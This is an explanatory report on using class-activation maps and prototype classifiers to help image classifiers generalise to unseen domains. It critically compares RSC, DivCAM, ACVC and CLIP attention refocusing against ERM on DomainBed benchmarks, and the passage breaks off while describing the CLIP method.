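# Explainability methods for domain generalisation: class-activation guidance and prototype classifiers

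## Background: unseen domains, activation maps and prototypes

Domain generalisation aims to train models that work on data unlike their training data. A classifier that sorts photographs almost without error may fail on drawings of the same objects, and one trained on scans from some hospitals may fail on scans from another. This difference between the training data and the data a model is used on is called distribution shift. A domain is a set of data from one set of conditions, such as photographs, sketches, one hospital's scans or the pictures from one fixed camera. Researchers train a model on several domains and test it on another that they kept out of training.

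Explainability research has another aim, which is to show a person what a network's output depends on, for instance by colouring the parts of a picture that raised the score for "cow", or by displaying training examples that the picture resembles. Using such a tool during training might also make the network more robust to distribution shift. If a heat map can show that a classifier relies on the wrong part of a picture, a training procedure might use the same map to correct the classifier. However, explainability has long had a reputation for reducing accuracy.

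### A classifier that relies on the background

*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) opens with three pictures of cows and the labels that Clarifai, a commercial recognition service, gave them. For cows on an Alpine pasture, the top label was "cow", with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, the top five labels included no animals, only terms for water, shore and the absence of people. Clarifai labelled the third picture, also by the sea, "mammal" but not "cow".

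To measure the problem properly, Beery and her co-authors used images from camera traps, the heat- or motion-triggered cameras that biologists leave in the wild. Each camera stays in place, so its background hardly changes, and no photographer frames the shot. The dataset has 57,868 images from 20 places in the American Southwest. They trained a standard image network on ten of those places, held back nine for testing and used the last one for validation. The network misclassified 19.06% of the animals in images taken at the ten training places on other days, and 41.04% at the nine new places. The species were the same, and the overall mix of species was similar enough that they doubt it explains the higher error rate.

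Cropping each image to the animal, which removes most of the background, reduced errors to 8.14% at familiar places and 19.56% at new ones. The gap roughly halved in percentage points but grew slightly as a ratio. This is consistent with the background being part of the problem, but the experiment does not isolate its effect. Cropping also removes the need to find a small animal in a large frame, and lighting and camera type still differ between sites.

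From 2018 to 2021, the organisers of iWildCam, a yearly competition in classifying such images, split training and test data by camera location. *The iWildCam 2021 Competition Dataset* (2021) explains that they did this to avoid overfitting to one set of backgrounds. *WildIng* (2026) addresses a wider gap, between the African savanna and the semi-arid region where Beery and her co-authors got their images.

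A false cue is an image feature that predicts the label in the training data but not elsewhere. Most of the literature calls this a "spurious correlation". Background, texture and colour can all be false cues.

### The formal problem

Write $x$ for an image and $y$ for its label. There are $m$ source domains, each with its own probability distribution $D_1, \dots, D_m$ over pairs of images and labels, and from domain $d$ the researcher has $n_d$ labelled examples. The target domain has a distribution $D_t$ that differs from all of these. The aim is a classifier $f$ with a low expected loss on the target:

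$$R_t(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_t}\big[\ell(f(x), y)\big]$$

Here $\ell$ measures how wrong a prediction is. It is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. Schmidt (2021) formulates the problem this way in *Explainability-aided Domain Generalization for Image Classification*, a master's thesis discussed in later sections, and assumes that all domains share the same classes.

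Nobody can compute $R_t$ during training, because no example from $D_t$ is at hand. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) puts the average loss on the source data in its place:

$$R_{\text{ERM}}(f) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{d=1}^{m}\frac{1}{n_d}\sum_{i=1}^{n_d} \ell\big(f(x_i^d), y_i^d\big)$$

Ordinary training pools the source domains without using the fact that they are separate. It is the baseline that any domain generalisation method has to beat.

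Domain adaptation is a related but easier problem, because the training procedure also receives unlabelled images from the target domain and can adjust the network to them. In domain generalisation, training uses no target images, so every method has to assume that something about the relation between images and labels holds in all domains. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) point out in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* that nobody can test such an assumption in advance.

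*Gradient-Guided Annealing for Domain Generalization* (Ballas and Diou, 2025) gives a toy problem in which each point has two features. The first separates the classes, with one class centred at −2.5 and the other at 2.5. The second differs only between domains, with the two sources at −2.5 and 2.5 and the target at −7.5. A classifier that used only the first feature would do well in all three domains. Yet from one starting point, ERM with a fourth-degree polynomial found a boundary that used both features, which fit the sources well and failed on the target. Ballas and Diou's method, which looks for parameters at which the sources' gradients agree, found a boundary that relied mostly on the first feature, with a slightly higher training loss. A low source loss therefore doesn't guarantee that the network uses the right feature, although Ballas and Diou add that ERM can also find a good solution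 if it starts from the right place.

The network $f = w \circ \phi$ consists of a feature extractor $\phi$, which turns an image into a set of features, and a classifier $w$, which turns those features into one score per class. Training methods that use activation maps mostly act on the features, while prototype methods replace $w$.

Researchers evaluate domain generalisation methods with leave-one-domain-out testing. With four domains, they hide one, train on the other three, and measure accuracy on the hidden one, repeating this until each domain has served as the target. They usually publish the average of the four scores.

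### The five common datasets

PACS is named after its domains: photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. It contains 9,991 images in seven classes, such as dog, guitar and house, and the domains differ in style.

VLCS contains only photographs, with 10,729 images in five classes. Its four domains are older photo collections (PASCAL VOC, LabelMe, Caltech101 and SUN09), so they differ in how their images were collected.

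Office-Home has 15,588 images of 65 kinds of everyday objects in four domains: art, clip art, product pictures without a background, and ordinary photographs.

Terra Incognita is a subset of the camera-trap data, with 24,788 images in ten classes. Its four domains are the locations with the most images. Of the five datasets, it is the closest to the background problem described above.

DomainNet is by far the largest, with 586,575 images in 345 classes. Its six domains are clip art, infographics, paintings, real images, sketches and "quickdraw" (doodles by players of an online drawing game).

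Average accuracy on these datasets hides large differences between target domains. In the first version of the Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz study, ERM reached 97.8% on PACS when the target was photographs and 79.1% when it was sketches. On DomainNet, it reached 60.6% on real images and 12.8% on quickdraw. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz wonder whether some of these tasks are realistic, since anyone who wanted to classify cartoons would first label a few.

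### DomainBed, and why the validation rule matters

Before 2020, papers in this field differed in network size, data augmentation (such as random crops and colour changes) and how they chose their settings, so a gain over earlier work could come from any of these. DomainBed, the test framework of Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, holds all three constant. For all five datasets above, it uses ResNet-50, a common image network, already trained on the photo collection ImageNet. For each algorithm and target domain, it trains 20 models, each with a random combination of settings. It splits every domain into 80% for training or final evaluation and 20% for choosing among the 20 models. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeated the whole study three times with new random choices and reported means with standard errors. For the first version, this meant training 45,900 networks.

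None of the nine algorithms improved on ERM's average by more than one point under any rule for choosing settings. The conference version, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021), covered fourteen algorithms and reached the same result, with no improvement statistically significant at the 5% level. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz offer an explanation for the near-ties: many of the methods reduce to ERM when one of their settings is zero. They also warn that their finding does not refute earlier papers, since a better implementation of some method might still outperform ERM.

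DomainBed offers three rules for choosing settings. Training-domain validation picks the model with the best accuracy on held-out data from the source domains, assuming that the source and target are alike. Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation trains with each source domain held out in turn and picks the settings that do best on the held-out domains, assuming that the target is drawn from the same family of domains as the sources. This is a way of choosing settings and is distinct from leave-one-domain-out testing. Oracle validation picks the model that does best on a sample from the target. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not accept oracle validation as a valid benchmark and ask researchers to label results that use it. They also limit its advantage by allowing each combination of settings to be evaluated on the target only once, at the end of training.

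ERM's average accuracy in the 2020 version, in per cent, shows how much hangs on this choice:

| Dataset | Training-domain validation | Leave-one-domain-out validation | Oracle validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLCS | 77.4 | 76.8 | 77.8 |
| PACS | 85.7 | 83.3 | 87.1 |
| Office-Home | 67.5 | 67.3 | 67.1 |
| Terra Incognita | 47.2 | 46.2 | 52.7 |
| DomainNet | 41.2 | 40.8 | 41.6 |

On Terra Incognita, switching to the oracle rule adds 5.5 points to the same algorithm's score, far more than the one-point margin that no method exceeded on average. On Office-Home it adds nothing, perhaps because the oracle rule does not allow early stopping. The figures also differ slightly between versions of the study; in the conference paper, ERM scores 85.5 on PACS.

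Colored MNIST, a synthetic set that DomainBed includes alongside the five, shows clearly how source data can mislead model selection. Handwritten digits are sorted into two classes, low and high, a quarter of the labels are flipped at random, and the digits are then coloured. Colour matches the label in 90% of the images in one domain, 80% in another and only 10% in the last. If the last domain is the target, a classifier that uses colour is right on about 85% of the source images and 10% of the target images, while one that uses the shape of the digit is right on about 75% of both. Validation on source data therefore favours the colour classifier. With training-domain validation, ERM scored 10.0% on this target, and invariant risk minimisation (IRM), a method that looks for features on which one linear classifier is best in every domain, scored 10.1%. With oracle validation, IRM rose to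 65.2% and ERM to 30.0%. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) gives the same explanation for the general case, that models with high validation accuracy often do badly on the target because the validation data contain the false cue too.

One dataset of this kind can reverse a ranking. Averaged over all seven DomainBed datasets, IRM scores lower than ERM with training-domain validation (66.0 against 67.0) but higher under the oracle rule (69.2 against 68.9). Without Colored MNIST, ERM is ahead under the oracle rule too, by almost two points. *Understanding Hessian Alignment for Domain Generalization* (2023) adds that the oracle rule favours algorithms with more settings to adjust, because each setting is another way to fit the test data. A method's oracle score is therefore comparable only with that of an ERM baseline also selected by the oracle rule.

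DomainBed also has weaknesses. In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) suspected that ImageNet training leaks information about the target, since many target domains are photographs much like ImageNet's. They compared updating the whole network on the source domains with updating only its last layer, which keeps the ImageNet features unchanged. On Office-Home, updating only the last layer gave 67.9% and updating the whole network gave 65.5%, so adapting the features to the source domains did not help on the target. On PACS sketches, which look nothing like ImageNet, the last layer alone gave 45.9% and the full network 77.1%. When the network was pretrained without labels, full training did better on Office-Home too. Yu and colleagues also note that DomainBed cannot prevent researchers from using target results to narrow the range of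 settings in advance. For this report, a gain on sketches or at new camera sites is better evidence than a gain on a photographic domain.

### Class activation maps

A convolutional network's feature extractor produces $K$ feature maps, each a grid of $H \times W$ numbers that are high where some learned pattern occurs in the image. Let $z^k_{ij}$ be the value of map $k$ at position $(i,j)$. Zhou and colleagues, whose method Schmidt describes, considered networks with a simple ending: average each feature map to a single number, multiply it by a weight $w_{k,c}$ that links map $k$ to class $c$, and add up the products to get the class score. The class activation map (CAM) skips the averaging:

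$$M_c(i,j) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{k,c}\, z^k_{ij}$$

The class activation map $M_c$ for class $c$ is computed by multiplying each feature map's activation by its class weight and adding the results at each position. Because averaging and adding can be done in either order, the mean of $M_c$ over all positions equals the score for class $c$, apart from any constant term. The map therefore divides the score among regions of the image. Suppose one feature map responds to horns and another to grass. If training has given grass a large weight for "cow", the map for "cow" will be bright over the pasture, and a viewer can see that the network may fail to recognise a cow on a beach.

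The formula only works for networks with that ending. Selvaraju and colleagues removed the restriction with Grad-CAM, which replaces the class weight with a gradient. Let $s_c$ be the score for class $c$ before the scores become probabilities. The importance of feature map $k$ is the gradient of $s_c$ with respect to that map, averaged over positions:

$$g^k_c = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i=1}^{H}\sum_{j=1}^{W}\frac{\partial s_c}{\partial z^k_{ij}}$$

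The heat map is then the weighted sum of the feature maps, with negative values set to zero:

$$M_c(i,j) = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_{k=1}^{K} g^k_c\, z^k_{ij}\Big)$$

For a network that ends in global average pooling and one linear layer, the gradient at every position is $w_{k,c}/(HW)$, so Grad-CAM gives the positive part of the CAM up to a constant factor. For other networks, the gradient only describes how the score responds to a small change in the features, so the map is an approximation.

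The Grad-CAM formula needs only the image, its label and the current network, which are all available at each training step, so nobody has to mark where the cow is. A training procedure can therefore compute the map and use it immediately, as Schmidt's DivCAM does when it hides the regions where the map's values are highest.

The formulas limit the map in two ways. First, the map is coarse because, for ResNet, it is a seven-by-seven grid that software enlarges to the size of the image. Second, it shows where the evidence is but not what that evidence is. On Colored MNIST, the false cue is on the digit itself, so a network that relied on colour alone could have a map that looks perfect. Activation maps are therefore more useful when the background shifts, as in Terra Incognita, than when colour or drawing style shifts, as in PACS.

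### Prototype classifiers

A prototype is a point in feature space that represents a class or part of one. In the simplest version, each class has one prototype, often the average of the features of its training images. This version comes from research on learning from very few examples. To classify a new image, the network computes its features, measures their distance to every prototype and chooses the class of the nearest one.

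Other versions learn the prototypes during training. Schmidt describes a network by Li and colleagues that measures the distance from the image's features to each prototype, then weights these distances in its last layer to compute class scores. A decoder, trained alongside, turns each prototype back into a viewable picture. In ProtoPNet, by Chen and colleagues, a prototype represents part of an object, such as a bird's head, and the network compares it with every patch of the feature maps. The explanation shows that a patch of the image resembles a patch of a training image, and that this resemblance raised the score for the species.

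Drawing a Grad-CAM activation map does not affect the network's predictions. A prototype classifier, however, computes its predictions from distances to prototypes, so the distances that explain a prediction also produce it. The classifier can still rely on false cues, because these distances are measured between features. If the feature extractor encodes grass along with cow, a prototype from pasture photographs will also encode grass.

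### Source accuracy and target accuracy

Schmidt argues against the traditional view that explainability reduces accuracy. On that view, a model that people can follow has to take a restricted form, which rules out some models that would have predicted better. The usual example is the decision tree, which is easy to read and does poorly on images.

The argument is about source accuracy, which is accuracy on data like the training data. Target accuracy, which is accuracy on the unseen domain, may not change in the same direction. On Colored MNIST, preventing the network from using colour would lower source accuracy, the traditional measure, from about 85% to 75% but raise target accuracy from 10% to 75%.

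On ordinary benchmarks, however, better accuracy on familiar data may be a dominant factor behind better accuracy on new domains, as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suggest from the strong results of ERM with a larger network. If so, a method that gives up source accuracy to provide an explanation will usually lose target accuracy too, unless the lost accuracy came mostly from a false cue.

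## Benchmark tests of training guided by activation maps

Some training methods hide part of the evidence from a network while it learns. The network then fits the source data less closely, but it has to find other evidence, which may also work in the target domain. One way to choose what to hide is to use an activation map. Two methods of this kind have results in DomainBed, so they can be compared with well-tuned ordinary training. Representation Self-Challenging (RSC) uses gradients to choose what to hide, and DivCAM uses Grad-CAM maps.

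### Representation Self-Challenging

*Self-Challenging Improves Cross-Domain Generalization* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) compares ordinary training to teaching a child from a picture book. The child may stop at "cats have chubby faces" if that is enough to tell every cat in the book from every dog. When asked for more differences, the child may start to notice ears and body size, which helps with real animals. RSC forces a similar search by suppressing the features the network relies on most during training.

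It has three steps:

1. Locate. The network computes the features $z$ of its last convolutional layer and the score $s_y$ of the true class. RSC takes the gradient $g = \partial s_y / \partial z$, which measures how strongly the score would respond to a small change in each feature.
2. Mute. RSC sets to zero the features whose gradients are among the top $p$ per cent. If $q_p$ is the threshold for that group, the masked features are
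$$\tilde{z}_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } g_i \ge q_p \\ z_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$
3. Update. The network classifies the image from $\tilde{z}$, and the usual cross-entropy loss on that prediction updates all of its weights, including those of the feature extractor.

RSC adds no parameters to the network and needs no domain labels. It acts only during training, and at test time the network uses all its features.

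In a ResNet-18, the last convolutional layer produces 512 feature maps of seven by seven positions. The channel-wise form of RSC averages the gradient over the 49 positions and mutes whole feature maps, each of which removes one learned pattern wherever it occurs in the image. The spatial form averages over the 512 channels and mutes positions, each of which removes everything the network has computed about one region. For their main results, Huang et al. chose between the two forms with equal probability and muted a third of the channels or positions in a third of the images in each batch. The unmasked images let the network learn the basic clues.

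Huang and colleagues also give a theoretical argument. Let $\Gamma$ be the gap between the loss with masking and the loss without it. They assume that masking multiplies the loss by some factor $\gamma > 1$ and that the learning rate $\eta$ is small. Each update then shrinks the gap:

$$\Gamma_{t+1} = \Gamma_t - \Big(1 - \frac{1}{\gamma_t}\Big)\,\eta\,\lVert \tilde{g} \rVert^2$$

Here $\tilde{g}$ is the gradient of the masked loss with respect to the network's parameters. The update follows this gradient, so the masked loss falls by $\eta\lVert\tilde{g}\rVert^2$. If $\gamma$ stays fixed, the unmasked loss falls by only $1/\gamma$ of that amount, and the gap narrows by the difference. On PACS, the measured gap fell steadily after the first epoch (one pass through the training data). RSC therefore seems to make a network less dependent on the masked features.

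Extending this result to new domains requires further assumptions. The gap appears in a bound on how far source and target error can differ, but Huang and colleagues derive the bound only for the classifier, with the features held fixed, and assume that the same classifier is best in every domain. In practice, the features left after masking may themselves be false cues, in which case masking cannot help.

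### DivCAM

Schmidt's DivCAM (Diversified Class Activation Maps) builds on the observation that the averaged gradients in channel-wise RSC are Grad-CAM's importance weights. A gradient measures how the score would respond to a feature, regardless of how much of that feature the image contains. Grad-CAM multiplies the gradient by the feature's value to map the regions that raised the score in a particular image, and DivCAM hides those regions.

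For each batch, DivCAM computes the Grad-CAM map of the true class for every image and sets the features at the top $p$ share of positions to zero in all channels. It then keeps the mask only for the share $b$ of images with the highest predicted probability for the true class, and restores the features of the others. The network trains on the resulting features. In the variant DivCAM-S, the share of masked images rises linearly over training, so that most of the masking comes after the network has learned to distinguish the classes.

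A small example shows the arithmetic. Suppose the last layer has two feature maps of two by two positions,

$$z^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad z^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the true class has weight 2 for the first and −1 for the second. Average pooling gives 1.5 and 0.75, so the class score, or logit, is $2 \times 1.5 - 0.75 = 2.25$. The Grad-CAM importance of each feature map is its weight divided by the four positions, which gives 0.5 and −0.25, and the heat map is

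$$M = \max\big(0,\; 0.5\,z^1 - 0.25\,z^2\big) = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

If DivCAM hides the top quarter of positions, it sets the top-left entry of both feature maps to zero. The averages become 0.5 and 0.75, and the logit drops to $2 \times 0.5 - 0.75 = 0.25$. This decrease of 2 equals the map's value at the hidden position.

The mask also changes what the network learns from the image. Suppose there is one other class, with a logit of 0 throughout. The mask lowers the probability of the true class from 0.90 to 0.56 and raises the cross-entropy loss from 0.10 to 0.58. Without the mask, one step of gradient descent would raise the two class weights by 0.14 and 0.07, each times the learning rate. With the mask, it raises them by 0.22 and 0.33, so the larger increase now goes to the second feature map, which had counted against the class. This improves a cow classifier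 if the first map responds to grass and the second to horns, but makes it worse if the two are reversed, and the method does not distinguish between these cases.

With the same numbers, channel-wise RSC would mute the whole first feature map and lower the logit to −0.75. Spatial RSC, as published, could not choose a position, because the gradient is 0.5 everywhere in the first feature map and −0.25 everywhere in the second, which averages to 0.125 over channels at all four positions. The same tie occurs in any network that ends in global average pooling and one linear layer, including ResNet. Schmidt points out that the RSC paper does not mention this problem, but that its official code avoids it by taking the gradients from an earlier convolutional layer and shrinking them to fit.

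Schmidt also shows how the maps change during training. For one giraffe, the map first covers the neck, then more of the overall shape, and finally the torso. For an elephant, it starts on the trunk and later takes in the shape. These two chosen examples fit the intended mechanism. However, both maps begin on the animal, so they do not show DivCAM moving a network away from a background.

### Results in DomainBed

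Schmidt ran RSC and DivCAM-S in DomainBed with ResNet-50 and took the other methods' results from Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz. The table gives accuracy in per cent and includes CORAL, which had the best average of all the methods compared. CORAL trains the network so that its features have the same covariances in every source domain.

| Validation | Method | VLCS | PACS | Office-Home | Terra Incognita | DomainNet | Average |
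|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain | ERM | 77.5 | 85.5 | 66.5 | 46.1 | 40.9 | 63.3 |
| Training-domain | RSC | 77.1 | 85.2 | 65.5 | 46.6 | 38.9 | 62.7 |
| Training-domain | DivCAM-S | 77.8 | 85.4 | 65.2 | 48.0 | 40.7 | 63.4 |
| Training-domain | CORAL | 78.8 | 86.2 | 68.7 | 47.6 | 41.5 | 64.5 |
| Oracle | ERM | 77.6 | 86.7 | 66.4 | 53.0 | 41.3 | 65.0 |
| Oracle | RSC | 77.8 | 86.2 | 66.5 | 52.1 | 38.9 | 64.3 |
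| Oracle | DivCAM-S | 78.1 | 87.2 | 65.2 | 51.3 | 41.0 | 64.6 |
| Oracle | CORAL | 77.7 | 87.1 | 68.4 | 52.8 | 41.8 | 65.5 |

With training-domain validation, DivCAM-S and ERM perform almost equally, averaging 63.4 and 63.3. Some closeness is expected because DivCAM becomes ERM when no images are masked, and the random search could pick any share of images to mask, from none to all. DivCAM-S's lead of 0.1 comes entirely from Terra Incognita. On the other four datasets, ERM averages 67.6 and DivCAM-S 67.3.

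DivCAM-S gains 1.9 points over ERM on Terra Incognita, where the background shifts and activation maps should help, but the margin of error on ERM's score alone is 1.8. Its loss of 1.3 points on Office-Home is smaller but much more certain, because both scores have margins of 0.3. Schmidt does not explain the loss. One possible reason is that masking forces the network to change its ImageNet features more, whereas keeping them helps on Office-Home, as Yu and colleagues found when they updated only the last layer.

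The oracle rule, which selects models using target data, reverses the result on Terra Incognita, where ERM leads DivCAM-S by 53.0 ± 0.3 to 51.3 ± 0.5. The rule adds 6.9 points to ERM's score and only 3.3 to DivCAM-S's. The ERM runs evidently included models that did better at a new camera site than any that DivCAM-S produced, but validation on source data did not pick them out. Perhaps masking makes the runs more alike, so that a bad choice of settings lowers the score less. That would be useful in practice, when there is no target data to choose with, but the margin on ERM's source-validated score is too large to be sure.

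DivCAM-S compares better with RSC, which it beats by 0.7 points on average with training-domain validation and by 1.8 on DomainNet, where the margins are small. RSC scores two points below ERM on DomainNet, and choosing the mask by Grad-CAM closes most of that gap. Schmidt correctly describes DivCAM-S as fourth-best on this dataset, but ERM is third. Averaged over the five datasets, DivCAM-S shares fourth place among the fifteen methods with complete results, and under the oracle rule it comes seventh.

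### The claim to the state of the art

Schmidt claims in the abstract that methods from the explainability literature can achieve state-of-the-art performance in domain generalisation. For DivCAM-S, this claim is based on a PACS test outside DomainBed, with the smaller ResNet-18 and the dataset's official split, in which DivCAM-S reached 84.10%. The published figure for RSC in the same setting is 85.15%, which would put DivCAM-S second. Schmidt instead compares DivCAM-S with an RSC figure of 83.12%, the average of five new runs of the official RSC code.

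A rerun by the same person is a reasonable comparison, but the 1.0-point lead is small next to the other uncertainties. The figures for the remaining methods come from earlier papers. Schmidt gives 79.05% for ordinary training and Huang and colleagues give 79.94%, although both cite the same source. DivCAM-S also had a tuned learning-rate schedule in this test. Schmidt acknowledges this and reports that tuning the schedule of almost any of the methods raised accuracy more than switching to a better method did. In DomainBed, with ResNet-18 and training-domain validation, DivCAM-S reached 82.1% on PACS.

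RSC's original gains shrank in the same way. Huang and colleagues reported that accuracy on PACS rose from 71.52% with ordinary training (ERM) to 76.05% with RSC using AlexNet, an older network, from 79.94% to 85.15% using ResNet-18, and from 83.29% to 87.83% using ResNet-50. In DomainBed, also with ResNet-50, ERM scores 85.5% and RSC 85.2%. ERM's score is about two points higher under DomainBed's tuning and RSC's is more than two points lower, which eliminates RSC's original lead of 4.5 points.

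Most of RSC's original gain came from sketches. With ResNet-50, RSC raised accuracy on sketches from 70.63% to 83.35%, while accuracy on photographs barely changed. Huang and colleagues suggest that a model may need to understand what an object is to recognise it in a drawing without colour. However, much of the gain seems to have come from a weak baseline. ERM reached 79.1% on sketches without any masking in the first DomainBed study, and DivCAM-S reached 79.2% in Schmidt's tests with the same network.

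The way Huang and colleagues chose their settings probably raised RSC's reported accuracy. They tried several values of each setting on PACS, compared average accuracy on the target domains, and used the best values in the main comparison on the same dataset. Muting half the positions gave 82.91%, and muting a third gave 83.95%. Applying RSC to a third of the images instead of half raised this to 84.17%, and adding the channel-wise form raised it to 85.15%. They made each choice using target data, which amounts to oracle validation, although they did not call it that. The final step also changed the method, so selection cannot explain all of the 2.2-point rise.

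The other results are harder to explain this way because they came from using the same settings on other datasets. With AlexNet, RSC raised average accuracy on VLCS from 72.76% to 75.43%. On ImageNet-Sketch, where the network trains on ImageNet photographs and must recognise drawings from 1,000 classes, it raised accuracy from 12.04% to 16.12%. Both baselines were again copied from earlier papers.

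RSC also raised accuracy on ordinary ImageNet, where training and test images come from the same source. Accuracy rose from 76.13% to 77.18% with ResNet-50 and by 0.6 points with the much larger ResNet-152. The baselines are the published PyTorch models, so the amount of training may also differ. If RSC caused the gain, masking does not have to reduce source accuracy, and it would work partly as a general guard against overfitting, like dropout, which switches off random units during training. A better score on a new domain would then not be enough to show that the network had stopped using a false cue.

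### Whether better maps make better masks

If DivCAM works because the map finds the right region to hide, a better map should give better results. Schmidt tested four additions to DivCAM-S. Two come from research on locating objects with activation maps, and two try to make the source domains more alike:

- Threshold average pooling (TAP) averages only the strong activations in each feature map. Ordinary averaging gives a low value to a pattern that is strong but covers a small area.
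- The homogeneous negative CAM loss (HNC) penalises peaks in the maps of wrong classes, since a network often produces a bright spot for an object that is not in the image.
- A conditional domain-adversarial network (CDANN) tries to guess from an activation map which domain the image came from, while the main network learns to make this guess impossible.
- Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how far apart the average features of two domains lie, and training reduces that distance.

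All four lowered average accuracy on PACS under training-domain validation:

| Method (ResNet-50) | Sketches, training-domain | PACS average, training-domain | PACS average, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| DivCAM-S | 79.2 | 85.4 | 87.2 |
| with TAP | 75.3 | 84.0 | 87.6 |
| with HNC | 71.7 | 83.8 | 86.5 |
| with CDANN | 74.8 | 84.0 | 86.2 |
| with MMD | 75.8 | 84.9 | 87.1 |

The additions lower scores mostly on sketches. On the other three domains together, HNC and MMD did slightly better than plain DivCAM-S. Scores on sketches also vary a lot between repeats, by about three points for both HNC and MMD. Under the oracle rule the differences shrink, and TAP comes out ahead. The additions have extra settings to tune, but the search still tries only 20 combinations, so some of the loss may come from poorly chosen settings.

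These results do not support the idea that a sharper map makes a network more robust, but they do not refute it either, because Schmidt does not report measuring whether the maps became sharper. For HNC, the thesis also replaces the original loss with an approximation that takes less compute and treats all the wrong classes as one.

The choice of images to mask also made little difference. Schmidt compared twelve versions of DivCAM on PACS with ResNet-18. The versions masked the most confident images, the images whose confidence the mask lowered most, or a random selection of correctly classified images, each with and without a schedule and with and without applying the rule to each domain separately. All twelve scored between 80.3% and 82.1%. Masking random correct images gave 81.4%, against 81.7% for the most confident ones. The schedule raised accuracy in three of the six pairs, lowered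 it in two and left one unchanged, although Schmidt says it helps in most cases.

Schmidt chose DivCAM-S for the main comparison because it had the highest of these scores. The scores are accuracies on the target domains, so selecting a method by them is the kind of leak that Yu and colleagues say DomainBed cannot prevent. The leak matters most for the PACS results, where DivCAM-S still only matched ERM.

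### Training for consistent maps

An activation map can also guide training without hiding anything. Adding fog to a photograph of a dog doesn't move the dog, so a network that recognises the dog should rely on the same region with and without the fog. *Attention Consistency on Visual Corruptions for Single-Source Domain Generalization* (Cugu, Mancini and colleagues, 2022) turns this requirement into a training loss. Its method, ACVC, is meant for the harder case in which all the training data come from a single domain. Mancini and Akata, two of the paper's authors, had supervised Schmidt's thesis.

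For each training image, ACVC picks one of 22 corruptions at random. Nineteen come from ImageNet-C, a standard robustness test, and include snow, blur, noise and heavy compression. The other three alter the image's frequencies, for instance by removing most of its colour and texture while keeping its outlines. None of them moves the object. The network classifies both versions, and ACVC computes the class activation map of the true class for each. A softmax over positions turns each map into a set of shares that add up to one. If $M_y$ and $\hat{M}_y$ are the results for the clean and the corrupted image, the consistency loss is their Jensen–Shannon divergence:

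$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CAM}} = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}\big(M_y \,\|\, A\big) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}\big(\hat{M}_y \,\|\, A\big), \qquad A = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(M_y + \hat{M}_y\big)$$

Here $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. The loss is zero when the two maps are identical and grows as they become more different. ACVC adds this loss to the cross-entropy on both images, along with a penalty on peaks in the maps of the three most likely wrong classes. The penalty closely resembles the HNC loss, which did not help DivCAM-S.

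Cugu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the photographs in PACS and tested it on the other three domains. They compared ACVC with ordinary training, with RandAugment, which applies randomly chosen image transformations, and with their own corruptions without the map losses. Accuracy is in per cent:

| Training on photographs | Art | Cartoon | Sketch | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 55.62 | 18.56 | 25.81 | 33.33 |
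| RandAugment | 67.81 | 28.94 | 36.96 | 44.57 |
| Corruptions only | 67.23 | 30.26 | 43.81 | 47.10 |
| ACVC | 67.80 | 30.31 | 46.42 | 48.18 |

ACVC improves on ordinary training by 14.9 points, of which 13.8 come from the corruptions and 1.1 from the map losses. Most of the gain from the map losses is on sketches, where ACVC's results vary by ±6.7 points, while accuracy on cartoons hardly changes. The best single run reached 54.67% with the map losses and 49.48% without them, which may mean that they help a great deal in some runs and not at all in others. Accuracy on photographs, the source domain, also rose slightly, from 98.52% to 99.22%.

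Cugu and colleagues fixed the learning rate, batch size and training length at values proposed in earlier work, which Huang and colleagues had also used. This limited how far Cugu's team could tune these settings to favour their own method. They also report the best results on DomainNet and on a new benchmark whose training photographs come from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes. In their tests, making the maps agree worked better than making the predictions agree.

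The consistency loss does not penalise a network for relying on the same false cue in both pictures. Fog, for example, leaves the pasture in place as well as the cow, so a network that relies on the grass produces identical maps with and without fog. The corruptions may still weaken a false cue by blurring it or removing its colour, but the loss only encourages the maps to match, whether or not they highlight the right region. The loss is therefore more useful when style changes, as in PACS, than when the background does.

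### Refocusing attention in CLIP

More recent work applies the idea to CLIP, a large model trained on pairs of images and captions. CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with short texts such as "a photo of a dog". In *Simulate, Refocus and Ensemble*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) argue that CLIP tends to attend to the whole image because it learned to match images with captions rather than to tell classes apart. They show examples in which its attention falls mainly on the background instead of the animal. Their method, SRE, tries to shift CLIP's attention to the relevant region without anyone having to mark that region.

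SRE first makes an altered copy of each training image by changing its colours, blurring it and reducing its colour information. As in ACVC, nothing moves. Both versions then pass through CLIP's image encoder twice. The first pass yields a list of tokens, which are vectors that mostly describe small patches of the image. SRE compares each token $z_l$ with a learned vector $\sigma$ and multiplies the token by the similarity between them, so that patches that look relevant to the task count for more. A small decoder turns the reweighted tokens into a correction $e_b$ for each layer $b$ of the encoder. In the second pass, the correction is added to the layer's input $X_b$ when the encoder computes its values, the content that attention mixes together:

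$$\hat{V}_b = W_{V_b}\,(X_b + e_b)$$

The correction can change the attention map only indirectly, through the input to later layers, because it does not enter the part of its own layer that determines which patches attend to which.

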